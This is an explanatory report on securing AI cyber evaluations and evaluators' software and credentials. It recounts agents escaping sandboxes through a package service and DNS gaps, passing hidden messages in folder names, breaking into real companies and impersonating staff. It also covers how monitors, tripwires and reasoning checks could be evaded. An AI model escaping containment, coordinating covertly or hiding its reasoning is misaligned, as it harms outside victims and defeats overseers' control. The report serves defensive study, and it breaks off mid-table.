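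Trying to load a website from inside a sandbox tests only the most obvious way out. OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed that test, because the agents got out through Artifactory, the package service. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model found another indirect route during training. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An evaluator therefore needs to list every system the sandbox can contact, then every system those systems can contact.

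Anthropic also asks evaluators to let the model look for holes in the sandbox before the real test. The model studies the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Staff watch closely, and the trial runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This makes sense because the model may be better at finding flaws than the people testing it. But a model that finds no way out in a short trial might still find one during thousands of later runs. The trial also wouldn't have helped at AISI, which had given its agents internet access on purpose.

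Evaluators should next confirm that each task can be solved, because OpenAI's agents mostly used their message board to discuss tasks that no model had ever solved. The simplest check is to run a known solution from start to finish. The harness should also check throughout the run that the target is still there, and end the run if it disappears, because a target in Anthropic's tests shut itself down after 24 hours.

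This check is hard to combine with some realistic tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Without a planned solution, an evaluator can't prove in advance that such a task is possible, but she can still let the model give up without penalty. Even a solvable task doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In July, some of AISI's agents went beyond their limits when they had everything they needed.

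Evaluators also need to check that fictional names don't belong to real websites. Irregular, whose own check missed a real website, now recommends repeating the check before each run because people register new names all the time. Evaluators could avoid the problem by using addresses that end in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own them, though a model might then guess that it was in an exercise. Checking names doesn't protect sites that a model finds for itself. One model in Irregular's tests moved on to a different site whose name was only somewhat similar.

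Finally, evaluators need to tell the model what is in scope. Anthropic recommends listing the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in every prompt, and writing the boundaries as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, as it did in the Irregular tests.

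Clear instructions help, but their effect can fade. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to Mythos 5 lost more than half its effect within three turns. A run can last for thousands of actions, so most decisions come long after the first prompt. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards.

### During the test

The lightest sandboxes are containers, which share the core of their operating system with the machine they run on. A flaw in that core can let a program take over the whole machine, and OpenAI's agents used such a flaw on 19 July to get out of Artifactory. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so a program inside it has to get past another barrier to reach the real machine. On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring virtual machines for all work in its research sandboxes.

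Virtual machines can fail too. On 9 July, an agent had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of OpenAI's own red-teaming agents. AISI was already using virtual machines in July, but its agents could do all their damage over a connection AISI had given them, so they never tried to break out.

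Network controls should therefore sit outside the sandbox, where an agent that takes over the sandbox can't change them. On 9 July, OpenAI's controls blocked the agent's first attempt to go online directly. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend allowing connections only to a strict list of approved destinations and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The list has to be short, and someone has to think about each entry. Frontier Security's sandbox blocked most sites but allowed GitHub, where Kimi K3 found the answers to its test.

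Shared services create another route and let agents cooperate. OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared Artifactory credential in early July, but the agents rebuilt their message board by putting messages in folder names. Removing a credential doesn't help if agents can still leave something for others to find. Each run should have its own short-lived credential and its own copy of any service it can write to, and sandboxes should not be able to change a shared package store. These measures would not stop agents from leaving each other messages on a public site, as they did at AISI.

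Sandboxes can also reveal more to an agent than the evaluator expects. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation it was in, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that could also send messages might use these details to deceive the staff.

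When containment fails, people need a stop command that works. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that during the September escape, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. The Australian guidance tells operators to test their emergency shutdown procedures, and the American guidance recommends drills.

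A stop command is safest where the agent can't reach it. An evaluator with a relay like METR's could cut off the model there, so the agent would get no further decisions from it. But programs the agent had already started would keep running, perhaps on somebody else's computer, as could have happened with the Modal customer's program. A full stop also requires shutting down the test machines and revoking their credentials.

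Staff also need permission to stop a test. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew which test had caused the alert but let the run continue. In August, the company was working on a way to stop a test automatically if on-call staff didn't respond quickly. This would be useful at weekends, when OpenAI received both its June alert and the one that exposed the attack on its research network in July.

### Alarms in a test where the task is an attack

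Ordinary security software looks for signs of an intruder, such as network scans, repeated password guesses or known attack code. A model in a hacking test is supposed to do all these things, so existing monitoring tools were of little use to Irregular.

False alarms are a bigger problem when incidents are rare. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, the upper limit of Irregular's estimate, and that a hypothetical monitor catches every bad run but also flags 1% of the good ones. In 10,000 runs it would raise about 101 alarms, about 100 of them false. Staff with a deadline of two or three days, as at Irregular, would have little time to investigate each one. If every alarm ended the run automatically, the false alarms would also cut off good runs and make the model look weaker than it is.

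A monitor can work better if it has a list of the systems in scope. It can then allow a scan of the practice server but raise an alarm if the same scan targets an unlisted address. This is fairly easy in an offline test, where any contact with an outside system suggests a problem. It is much harder when the agent may use the internet, because the monitor has to distinguish reading from sending or publishing, even on the same website. For example, an agent might download a tool from GitHub or propose malicious code there.

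Evaluators can also plant bait outside the permitted area, such as a false password that no model following the rules would need. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires", which could produce few false alarms even in a hacking test. However, a model that recognised the bait could avoid it, and bait inside a test environment would not detect what an agent does on a stranger's website.

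OpenAI and Anthropic also use models to read an agent's reasoning during the test. OpenAI's agents described their plans openly in July, but future models might not. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that a small part of its training had accidentally scored models partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It also adjusted its new training monitor to give models less incentive to learn to evade it. Evaluators should check the reasoning against network records, which show where the agent connected regardless of what it wrote.

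### After the test

OpenAI's agents left behind material that a different model later used to regain access. After copying the evidence, evaluators should destroy the machines used in a run and start the next run on clean ones. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend such single-use machines where possible. But a rebuilt machine that still has the same flaws is just as easy to break into, as OpenAI found after it rebuilt Artifactory.

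Evaluators should also revoke every credential of their own that the agent could have reached, and tell the owners of any others it found. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if someone forgets to revoke one. Cleaning up outside the test environment takes more work. After its July incident, the UK AI Security Institute had to ask GitHub to help remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted.

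Someone then has to review the transcripts. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It didn't begin the search that uncovered its first three intrusions until July, after OpenAI's disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute has released a free tool, Transect, which it says helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

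Reviewing tests may prevent the next attack by finding near-misses. When Anthropic scanned its recent internal tests, it found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. OpenAI had a similar chance in May, when one of its teams saw agents getting online without permission. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set criteria for recognising near-misses and scoring their severity, so staff don't have to work these out during an emergency.

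### How much protection do several layers give?

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Adding more layers helps, but it helps less if the same fault can defeat them all.

Suppose an evaluator has a sandbox, a separate firewall and a live monitor, and that each fails in 1 run out of 100. These failure rates are invented and don't describe any real system. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them fail in the same run is

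$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs. Over that many runs, the evaluator should expect about 0.14 complete failures, so there would probably be none. If one shared fault instead caused all the failures and defeated all three controls whenever it occurred, the evaluator should expect about 1,410 complete failures, even though each control would be as reliable as before.

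Even if only 1% of each control's failures come from the shared fault, that fault occurs about once in 10,000 runs and causes about 14 complete failures, 100 times the figure for independent controls. A fourth control would hardly help if the shared fault could defeat it too.

OpenAI's reliance on Artifactory was a shared fault of this kind, because one service gave agents both a route to the internet and a place to exchange messages. From there they also reached a store of secrets that included credentials for the company's security sensors. At Irregular, the shared fault was a misunderstanding that led Anthropic to think the tests were offline. Anthropic told the models so and had no reason to look for real websites in the transcripts. A monitor with the same false information might have treated the real victims as part of the exercise.

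The calculation also assumes that failures are random, but one open connection can affect every run in a set of tests, and an agent trying to escape will keep looking for the weakest point. OpenAI's plan addresses some of these problems. It separates the network controls around each sandbox from those around the whole group of machines, and is meant to stop compromised systems from changing their own network limits.

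### What have OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI changed?

All three organisations announced changes after the summer's incidents. The table separates the controls they reported as working from those they had not finished.

| Organisation | In place | Unfinished when last described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtual machines for research sandboxes; Artifactory removed from them; no internet access during frontier training; large-scale attacks on its own containment by its strongest models | Tools to stop tests by task or type of agent; automatic shutdown if staff don't respond; monitoring of every model that uses tools |
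| Anthropic | Live monitor that blocks escape attempts and ends the run; stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests; rules for outside evaluators | Repairs to misconfigured sandboxes; review of some high-risk training environments; limits on agents that employees run |
| AISI | Tighter limits on internet access; live monitoring; changes to how it designs tests | Later phases of its security work |

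In its August report, OpenAI listed several unfinished tools under the heading "Changes made", so readers could easily overestimate its progress. The failed shutdown on 20 September came less than four weeks later. OpenAI then paused training, and in October it described an "offline world" for its models. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training.

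Anthropic's monitor should act faster than the system OpenAI described in August because it blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem, then gave them another 30 to rule out a false alarm, so a real attack could continue for about an hour. Immediate blocking is safer for outsiders, but it will spoil some good tests if the monitor makes many mistakes. Anthropic hasn't said how often it makes them.

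AISI resumed most of its testing in October after completing a first phase of changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It then published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which proposes working with companies on practices that could later become formal standards. AISI isn't trying to impose any requirements for now.

### How realistic should a test be?

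Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may not show what a model could do for them. AISI gave its agents internet access for a similar reason, and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. If a test underestimates a model, its developer may release it with weak safeguards and put far more people at risk than the test would have.

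Giving a model internet access during a test can put people at risk who haven't agreed to take part. AISI says its staff must now justify this access instead of granting it by default. Access can also make a test less informative, as it did when Kimi K3 downloaded the answers.

Evaluators have less room to compromise on filters. OpenAI's normal filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, so a test with them on would have revealed almost nothing about the model's underlying ability. AISI still switches filters off, and did so for the Zero Energy results it published in December.

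Internet access is easier to divide up, because an evaluator can identify what the agent needs it for. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, but it could instead put a fixed collection of common tools inside the test environment. For browsing tasks, an evaluator can give the agent saved copies of real websites. Other tasks need fake services, such as a package registry or email provider. In some of its experiments, Anthropic had a language model invent the responses of every system the agent tried to use, so none of the agent's actions reached a real system.

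Evaluators must ensure that agents can't use a recorded copy of a website to reach the live site. OpenAI used a web cache to give some sandboxes internet content under central rules, but in May agents used it to send requests to Hugging Face with exposed credentials and created a repository there. If the copies had been stored inside the environment with no connection to the original sites, the agents could have read them without changing anything outside.

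These substitutes have drawbacks. Saved pages go out of date, and an agent may need one that nobody saved, which could make its task impossible. A model may also behave differently if it notices an imitation, so an offline test is probably better at measuring hacking skill than at showing whether the model would respect limits on the real internet.

Some questions may still require a live connection. For unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. A small evaluator like Larkfield could do most of its testing offline and save live access for a few runs. A person could watch each live run and approve anything the agent tries to send or publish before it goes out. Mythos 5 had to create an email account and register with PyPI before it could upload its malicious package, so a person who had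 to approve those steps could have stopped it.

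## How can researchers protect their machines, software and credentials?

A sandbox confines the commands run by the model under test, but the evaluator's harness runs outside it, with her permissions and often her keys. She needs other ways to keep malicious packages out of the harness and to limit what any that get in can steal.

### Checking software before it runs

A lock file lists the exact version and file hashes (checksums) of every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies. If a downloaded file doesn't match its recorded hash, the installer rejects it. PyPI's incident report on the March attacks recommends lock files to anyone building an application. It warns that the command "pip freeze" isn't a substitute because it lists only the names and versions of installed packages.

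The hashes matter because attackers can move a version label to a different file. According to Snyk, attackers moved Trivy's existing GitHub labels to a malicious release in March, so a pipeline set to use a familiar version could still get the malware. LiteLLM's pipeline didn't check a hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Willison notes that PyPI has since started rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, which makes one kind of substitution harder.

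A lock file can't show that a file was harmless when the team recorded it, so a team that created its lock file at noon UTC on 24 March could have locked in the malware. Lock files also don't cover software that a tool fetches each time it runs. In January 2026 the security company SafeDep demonstrated that an add-on for an AI assistant could pass review and turn malicious later without any change to its own files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that no reviewer could have caught this, because nothing malicious existed at the time of the review. Fixing the versions of everything the add-on fetches would have prevented it.

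Teams still have to install new software sometimes, and they can make this safer by setting the installer to ignore any release younger than, say, three or seven days. The delay gives other people time to find malware in the release. PyPI removed March's malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx within four hours, so a three-day delay would have been enough to avoid them.

A delay relies on somebody else to examine the release first. Delays could still work if everyone used them, because security companies look for malware in new packages without waiting for customers to install them. A researcher at one of these companies reported the October version of LiteLLM within half an hour. Patient attackers are a bigger problem. The XZ Utils backdoor was public for five weeks before anyone found it.

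*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 had tried its delay feature by the end of April 2026, usually setting it to seven days. In one project, the delay did nothing because someone had used the wrong name for the setting.

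A delay in Dependabot wouldn't have helped the FutureSearch engineer, whose code editor downloaded LiteLLM in the background. PyPI recommends setting the delay for the whole machine, so that the installer applies it every time.

Some teams install packages from an internal store of copies. Staff can then approve new releases in one place and look up which machines downloaded a bad one. But a store that fetches new releases automatically will also copy malicious ones, and may keep supplying them after PyPI has removed the originals. The store is also another program to defend, as OpenAI found when its agents reached the internet through Artifactory.

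### Checking where a release came from

Sigstore, a free signing system, lets a project sign its releases without storing a signing key. It issues a short-lived certificate tied to the identity of the build pipeline, as *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) explains. LiteLLM began signing releases this way in November. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who controlled the pipeline, as in October, could still get a valid signature.

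Trusted publishing similarly replaces a stored PyPI token with one that soon expires, but PyPI doesn't check whether the pipeline is uploading the right code. Evaluators who publish packages, as the UK AI Security Institute does with Inspect, should also follow PyPI's advice to have a person review each release.

A build record documents how a file was made, including the source code and pipeline used. SLSA, a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sets out what these records should contain and how well the build system should protect them from forgery. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to add these records so users could confirm where a release came from. It also adopted OpenSSF's Scorecard, which rates a project's security practices, but this didn't prevent the October attack.

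Someone also has to compare the build record with what it should contain. The Hacker News reported that in October the attacker made LiteLLM's pipeline fetch code from a GitHub account called Berri-AI instead of the real BerriAI. A complete build record might have included the extra hyphen, but few users would have spotted it. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) used a stronger check, comparing the release with LiteLLM's public source code and finding code that was not in it. Most small teams lack the skill to do this.

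*Kettle* (2026) argues that a build record may be only the supplier's own claim, and proposes using evidence from the computer's hardware so that customers can check it themselves. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that only between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages in four large registries, including PyPI and npm, had even a basic signed build record, so an evaluator who refused to install anything without one could currently do very little work.

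### Limiting what a thief can do with a credential

Ideally, each test uses a token that works for only one model and expires soon after the test ends. The October attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins within hours, but a one-hour token would probably have expired by then. Short lifetimes don't help if the malware uses the token immediately, or if the same machine holds a password that can create new tokens.

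Each project should have its own account and keys. A theft then affects only one project, and staff can more easily spot activity that doesn't belong there. They also have less reason to delay revoking a stolen key, because revoking it interrupts one project, whereas revoking a shared key stops the whole team's work.

The theft from METR in March cost about $600,000 over three weeks. A spending limit of $2,000 a day would have capped the loss at $42,000, and the refused requests might have alerted METR sooner. However, evaluators sometimes need to spend a lot in one day, so a low limit could interrupt a real test. A spending limit also does little to protect an unreleased model, because a thief could learn a good deal about it from a few dollars' worth of questions.

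In *Off Guard*, Cohen and Shriki (2026) scanned about 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Changing the default key and keeping the gateway off the public internet would remove this weakness.

Malware must also send the stolen credentials somewhere. In both LiteLLM attacks, it sent them to web addresses that resembled LiteLLM's own. A firewall that let the harness contact only its model services and package registry would have blocked those addresses. It would be less useful against malware that communicated through a permitted site.

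Hardware security keys are small devices that protect logins by proving the user's identity only to the website where she registered them, so a false login page gets nothing it can use. Older devices, such as RSA's, display a number that an employee can be tricked into typing into a false page. Hardware keys would have been a good defence against the password-stealing websites aimed at AI experts in July 2026, but they can't protect tokens issued after login, such as the GitHub tokens stolen from LiteLLM.

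When a key leaks, staff should revoke it immediately and investigate afterwards. A team is less likely to miss one, as Aqua and LiteLLM did, if it keeps a list of all its credentials, what each one gives access to and where to revoke it. After revoking a key, staff should try it to confirm that it no longer works.

### Opening files from strangers

Evaluators often need to run code they have no reason to trust. They can run it on a disposable machine, usually virtual or rented, which they create for a single job and then delete. The machine should hold no credentials and share no folders with the evaluator's laptop. This limits what malware can take, but it doesn't show whether a program is safe. Malware may do nothing during a short trial, so an evaluator who then copies the program to her laptop because it seemed fine loses that protection.

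The same machine is useful for models and datasets. Evaluators should choose a safer model format, such as safetensors, over pickle where they can. If a model is available only as a pickle file, they can convert it on a disposable machine and keep only the converted version. They should also turn off any option that lets a downloaded model or dataset run its own scripts. A safe format doesn't protect them from other programs in the repository, like the one in the fake Privacy Filter, and they can't tell from the format how the model will behave.

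An AI assistant that reads strangers' files shouldn't have access to the team's private code or keys, or be able to send anything out by itself. Asking the user to approve each action is weaker protection, because users often approve everything.

If a stranger proposes a collaboration, the evaluator should confirm the person's identity through a second channel that she finds herself. She could call the person's employer on its published number, or ask a colleague who knows them. Contact details in the message are useless for this, as is any meeting place the stranger provides, such as the fake Slack workspace that fooled the Axios maintainer. This check would probably expose someone posing as an Anthropic employee or using a stolen LinkedIn account, but not an infected file that a genuine colleague passes on by mistake.

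### Four attacks, measure by measure

The table gives estimates of how each measure would have helped an evaluator who installed the affected software or received the false code. Nobody has tested these estimates by rerunning the attacks with the measures in place. The table leaves out safer model formats and limits on AI assistants because none of the four attacks depended on a model file or an assistant.

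| Measure | Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | SolarWinds, 2020 | False research code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Prevent: keeps the older, clean version | Prevent: keeps the older, clean version | No effect: the official update was malicious | No effect: the hash would match the malicious file |
| Seven-day delay | Prevent: PyPI removed LiteLLM's bad versions within three hours | Prevent: PyPI removed the bad version within two hours | No effect: the code went unnoticed for months | No effect: attackers sent files directly or left them online for months |
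| Internal package copies | Limit: helps if staff hold back new releases | Limit: helps if staff hold back new releases | No effect: staff would have trusted the update | No effect: the file arrives by another route |
| Checking signatures and build records | No effect: LiteLLM adopted them later | No effect: the real pipeline signed the malware | No effect: SolarWinds signed the malware | No effect: attackers can sign their own files |
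| Trusted publishing by the supplier | Prevent: leaves no stored PyPI token to steal | No effect: the attacker controlled the approved pipeline | No effect: SolarWinds' own build pipeline was compromised | No effect: the attacker is the publisher |
| Short-lived, narrow keys | Limit: stolen keys soon expire or give little access | Limit: many keys expire before the attacker tries them | Limit: intruders can enter fewer systems | Limit: stolen keys give little access |
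| Spending limits | Limit: cap the bill for stolen keys | Limit: cap the bill for stolen model access | No effect: the attackers wanted intelligence | Limit: cap the bill for stolen cloud keys |
| Restricted outbound access | Limit: blocks the address that received stolen keys | Limit: blocks the address that received stolen keys | Prevent: the malicious code can't contact the attackers | Limit: may block the attackers' server |
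| Hardware-backed login | No effect: the malware took existing keys | No effect: the malware took existing keys | No effect: the malicious code came in an update | No effect: the malware doesn't need a login page |
| Fast revocation | Limit: stops later use of stolen keys | Limit: staff have only hours to act | Limit: discovery came months late | Limit: starts only when the victim notices |
| Disposable machines | No effect: users already trusted LiteLLM | No effect: users already trusted LiteLLM | No effect: users already trusted Orion | Prevent: the malware finds nothing worth stealing |
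| Identity check through a second channel | No effect: no stranger approached the user | No effect: no stranger approached the user | No effect: no stranger approached the user | Limit: exposes false colleagues but not bad downloads |

Signature checks do badly in these four cases, but they still help against an attacker who replaces a file after its release, as the Codecov attacker did. No package check in the table would have stopped the SolarWinds update, so an evaluator also needs measures that work after malware gets in.

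### The first day after a malicious install

Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla make up an evaluation team. At 9 a.m., Asha reads that a package she installed at 2 p.m. the day before steals credentials. She installed it on her laptop and on the server that runs the team's tests.

She stops the tests and disconnects both machines from the network. She leaves them on because turning them off could erase evidence in memory. Attackers have had 19 hours to use the keys, so the team acts without waiting to find out whether they did.

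Ben uses a clean computer to revoke credentials. He starts with keys to unreleased models, then moves on to accounts that can create other credentials, such as the team's email and cloud administrator accounts. He also ends existing login sessions, because some can survive a password change. By late morning he has covered everything the two machines could reach. LiteLLM went further in October, according to Jensen and Wang, and removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation until it knew which were safe.

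Meanwhile, Carla phones the AI companies whose keys were on the machines. They can block the keys, check for unfamiliar use and save their logs. She also writes down what the team does and when.

At 11 a.m., Asha borrows a clean laptop and looks for other copies of the package. Another tool may have installed it as a dependency, so she searches each machine instead of relying on the list of packages the team chose. She also checks the build pipeline and any container images the team built since yesterday afternoon. In March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) included scripts that searched pipeline records for the malicious versions.

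After lunch, the team copies the disks of the affected machines, then wipes and rebuilds them. Removing the package might not be enough. Singh found that the October version of LiteLLM also installed a background program that contacted the attackers every hour and could run new code. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the PyTorch machine-learning software, told people to delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs advised the March victims to look for anything the attackers had left behind. A team without a security specialist is safer rebuilding the machine than trying to clean it.

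At 3 p.m., Ben looks for anything attackers may have done in the team's name, such as publishing a package or changing its code. If he finds a release that nobody on the team made, he removes it and warns its users straight away.

The team then reviews its test results. The known LiteLLM malware stole credentials, and nothing suggests that it changed scores. But malware that can download new code could also change scores, so the team can't be sure that results from an affected machine are correct.

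| Results | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Tests run on an affected machine after 2 p.m. yesterday | Reruns them |
| Tests run elsewhere but scored on an affected machine after 2 p.m. | Scores the original transcripts again on a clean machine |
| Earlier tests whose records an affected machine could change | Compares the records with an untouched copy, and reruns the tests if there isn't one |
| Earlier tests whose records it couldn't change | Keeps them |
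| Tests run and scored entirely on clean machines | Keeps them after checking that they used no files from an affected machine |

The team may be unable to rerun some tests because the AI company has suspended the team's access or withdrawn the model. The team should keep the original results of those tests but mark them as unverified. Before going home, Carla tells each company which of its results are in doubt. Testing can resume with new keys once the machines are clean, though probably not that day.

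### What can a small team afford?

Waiting to update can leave known flaws open. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to stay on a safe version, such as 1.82.6, or move to a later release once it had been verified. Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but LiteLLM later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in how its gateway checked keys. After that disclosure, a team still on 1.82.6 would have been running software with a publicly known weakness.

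Update tools can also miss outdated software. *YUL* (2026) notes that an update bot detects an old dependency only after a developer has uploaded her code, so the copy on her machine may stay out of date for longer.

LiteLLM warns that attackers can now use AI agents to work out a flaw from its published fix before users have updated. For the worst flaws, it plans to distribute fixes privately before publishing them. For a gateway on the public internet, waiting seven days to install a security fix could therefore be more dangerous than installing it at once. PyPI recommends combining a delay with a scanner for known flaws. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for security fixes by default.

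Evaluators may also need a new package version on the day it comes out, perhaps because it is the first to support the model they are about to test. They could allow that one package early, on a separate machine that holds only that project's key.

A three-person team probably has nobody whose main job is security, so it should prefer measures that need little attention once they are set up. If it can adopt only five, a sensible order would be:

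1. **Narrow, short-lived keys for each project, with spending limits.** These reduce the damage in all four cases in the table, and also when a key leaks through a team member's mistake.
2. **Lock files with hashes.** These would have kept both malicious LiteLLM releases out of existing projects, and they also make tests easier to reproduce.
3. **A seven-day delay with an exception for security fixes.** This protects new projects and the moments when a team updates its lock files.
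4. **Disposable machines for strangers' code, models and datasets.** Evaluators handle these files more often than most programmers do.
5. **A list of credentials and a practised way to revoke them.** Writing the list might take an afternoon, and without it the team could waste the first hours of an emergency.

Hardware security keys rank a close sixth because they are cheap and easy to use. A team whose staff receive many messages from strangers might reasonably adopt them sooner. Restricting the harness's outbound access would have helped in all four cases, but someone has to keep the list of permitted addresses up to date, and a mistake can stop a test halfway through. A team with a part-time engineer to maintain the list should probably add this restriction next.

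## Who is responsible for the security of outside evaluators?

A small team can protect its own keys and packages, but it can't decide alone whether a model's filters should be off or whether the model may use the internet. The AI company controls the model, and an outside evaluator usually controls the machines that run the test, so each relies on checks that only the other can make. In 2026 they often had not agreed on who would make these checks.

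### Duties on both sides

The table gives one reasonable division of the work. It follows from who controls each part of a test, not from any published rule.

| Duty | AI company | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing scope | Approves the targets and permitted actions in writing | Proposes them, and checks that fictional names don't belong to anyone |
| Approving internet access and reduced safeguards | Decides on both together, for each model | Explains why the test needs them |
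| Checking isolation | Asks for evidence before switching filters off | Tests the sandbox before each set of runs and sends the results |
| Watching runs | Monitors what the model receives and sends | Monitors the network and the test machines |
| Stopping runs | Cuts off the model | Shuts down the machines and revokes credentials |
| Notifying victims | Supplies the model's transcripts and confirms that the victim knows | Makes first contact, using its network logs |

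In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and that it fixed the mistake the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Irregular was responsible for the controls, but its customers could have asked for proof of isolation before telling their models that they were offline.

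The harder duty at AISI was approval, because AISI gave agents internet access and switched off the filters in the same test. A model with no filters can do little harm in a closed sandbox, and a filtered model would probably refuse to attack a real website. Each permission is therefore much safer without the other, so someone has to approve the combination. After the incident, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope with testers and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, as well as isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. That list includes nearly every duty in the table, which suggests that OpenAI's earlier arrangements had left much undefined.

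An AI company can monitor an evaluation even when it runs on somebody else's machines, because anything the agent finds on a real website passes through the company's servers to reach the model. But only the evaluator can see what else leaves the test machine. Some evaluators may not want the company to read their runs, because the company would also learn the test questions.

AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, but OpenAI did not hear about its model's part in it until 3 August. AISI may have needed those six days to work out which models had done what. Still, a short first warning would have let OpenAI start checking its other tests for the same behaviour sooner.

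Public statements leave it unclear who warned the victims. OpenAI reported that the third parties affected at Irregular had been notified, but didn't say by whom. Google's Heather Adkins said, "We ensured the three entities were made aware," as quoted in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). A victim needs to know when the intrusion happened, which accounts the model used and what it took. That information may be split between the evaluator's logs and the AI company's transcripts, so a victim who hears from only one of the two organizations may not get all of it.

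Google also decided that it did not have to tell the public about the incidents, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It said they had caused no damage and did not count as misalignment. By then other companies had already described the fault at Irregular, so outsiders missed little information about it. But Google's silence kept them from learning for seven weeks that Gemini had guessed a password to get into a real system.

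The problem continued after the summer's reviews. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's site and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data. The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and the events involved another outside company, Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers apply to tests with reduced cyber safeguards, and a company that checked only hacking tests could miss a case like this one.

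### One supplier, four AI companies

Irregular confirmed in September that the breaches disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the problem was therefore largely one of managing a supplier, whereas four companies separately losing control of their models would have been a problem of what the models can do. Poor supplier management explains the open connection, but not why Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet.

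Relying on one supplier doesn't necessarily put more companies at risk on average. Suppose that any tester has a 10% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If four AI companies each use a different tester, and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one company has an incident is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34.$$

If all four companies use the same tester, the chance of an incident falls to 0.10, but an incident would affect all four. The expected number of affected companies is 0.4 either way.

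But a fault in a shared tester can also harm several companies at once. When Irregular paused its tests, its customers all lost a tester at the same time, possibly just before a release. A fault that distorts scores could mislead several companies in the same direction, so comparing their results wouldn't reveal it. A thief who got into the shared tester might also find keys to several companies' unreleased models.

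Outsiders may also struggle to find out how many clients a shared fault has affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular had declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Google already knew by then that it was among those affected. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but a contract could allow a tester to publish the number of affected clients without naming them.

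Specialised testers are still worth having. Few organisations can build a realistic cyber range, and a team that tests many models can learn from each of them. Running the same test for several companies makes the results easier to compare, and a shared supplier can quickly pass a warning from one customer to another. Irregular, for example, heard from Anthropic on 27 July and told OpenAI two days later.

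A company could keep most of these benefits while asking a second tester to repeat a sample of its most important tests on separate machines. This would work less well if both testers installed the same bad release of a harness.

### What each level of access puts at risk

Evaluators don't all need the same access to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box. The table adds a fourth, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

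| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a leak could expose | Security it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
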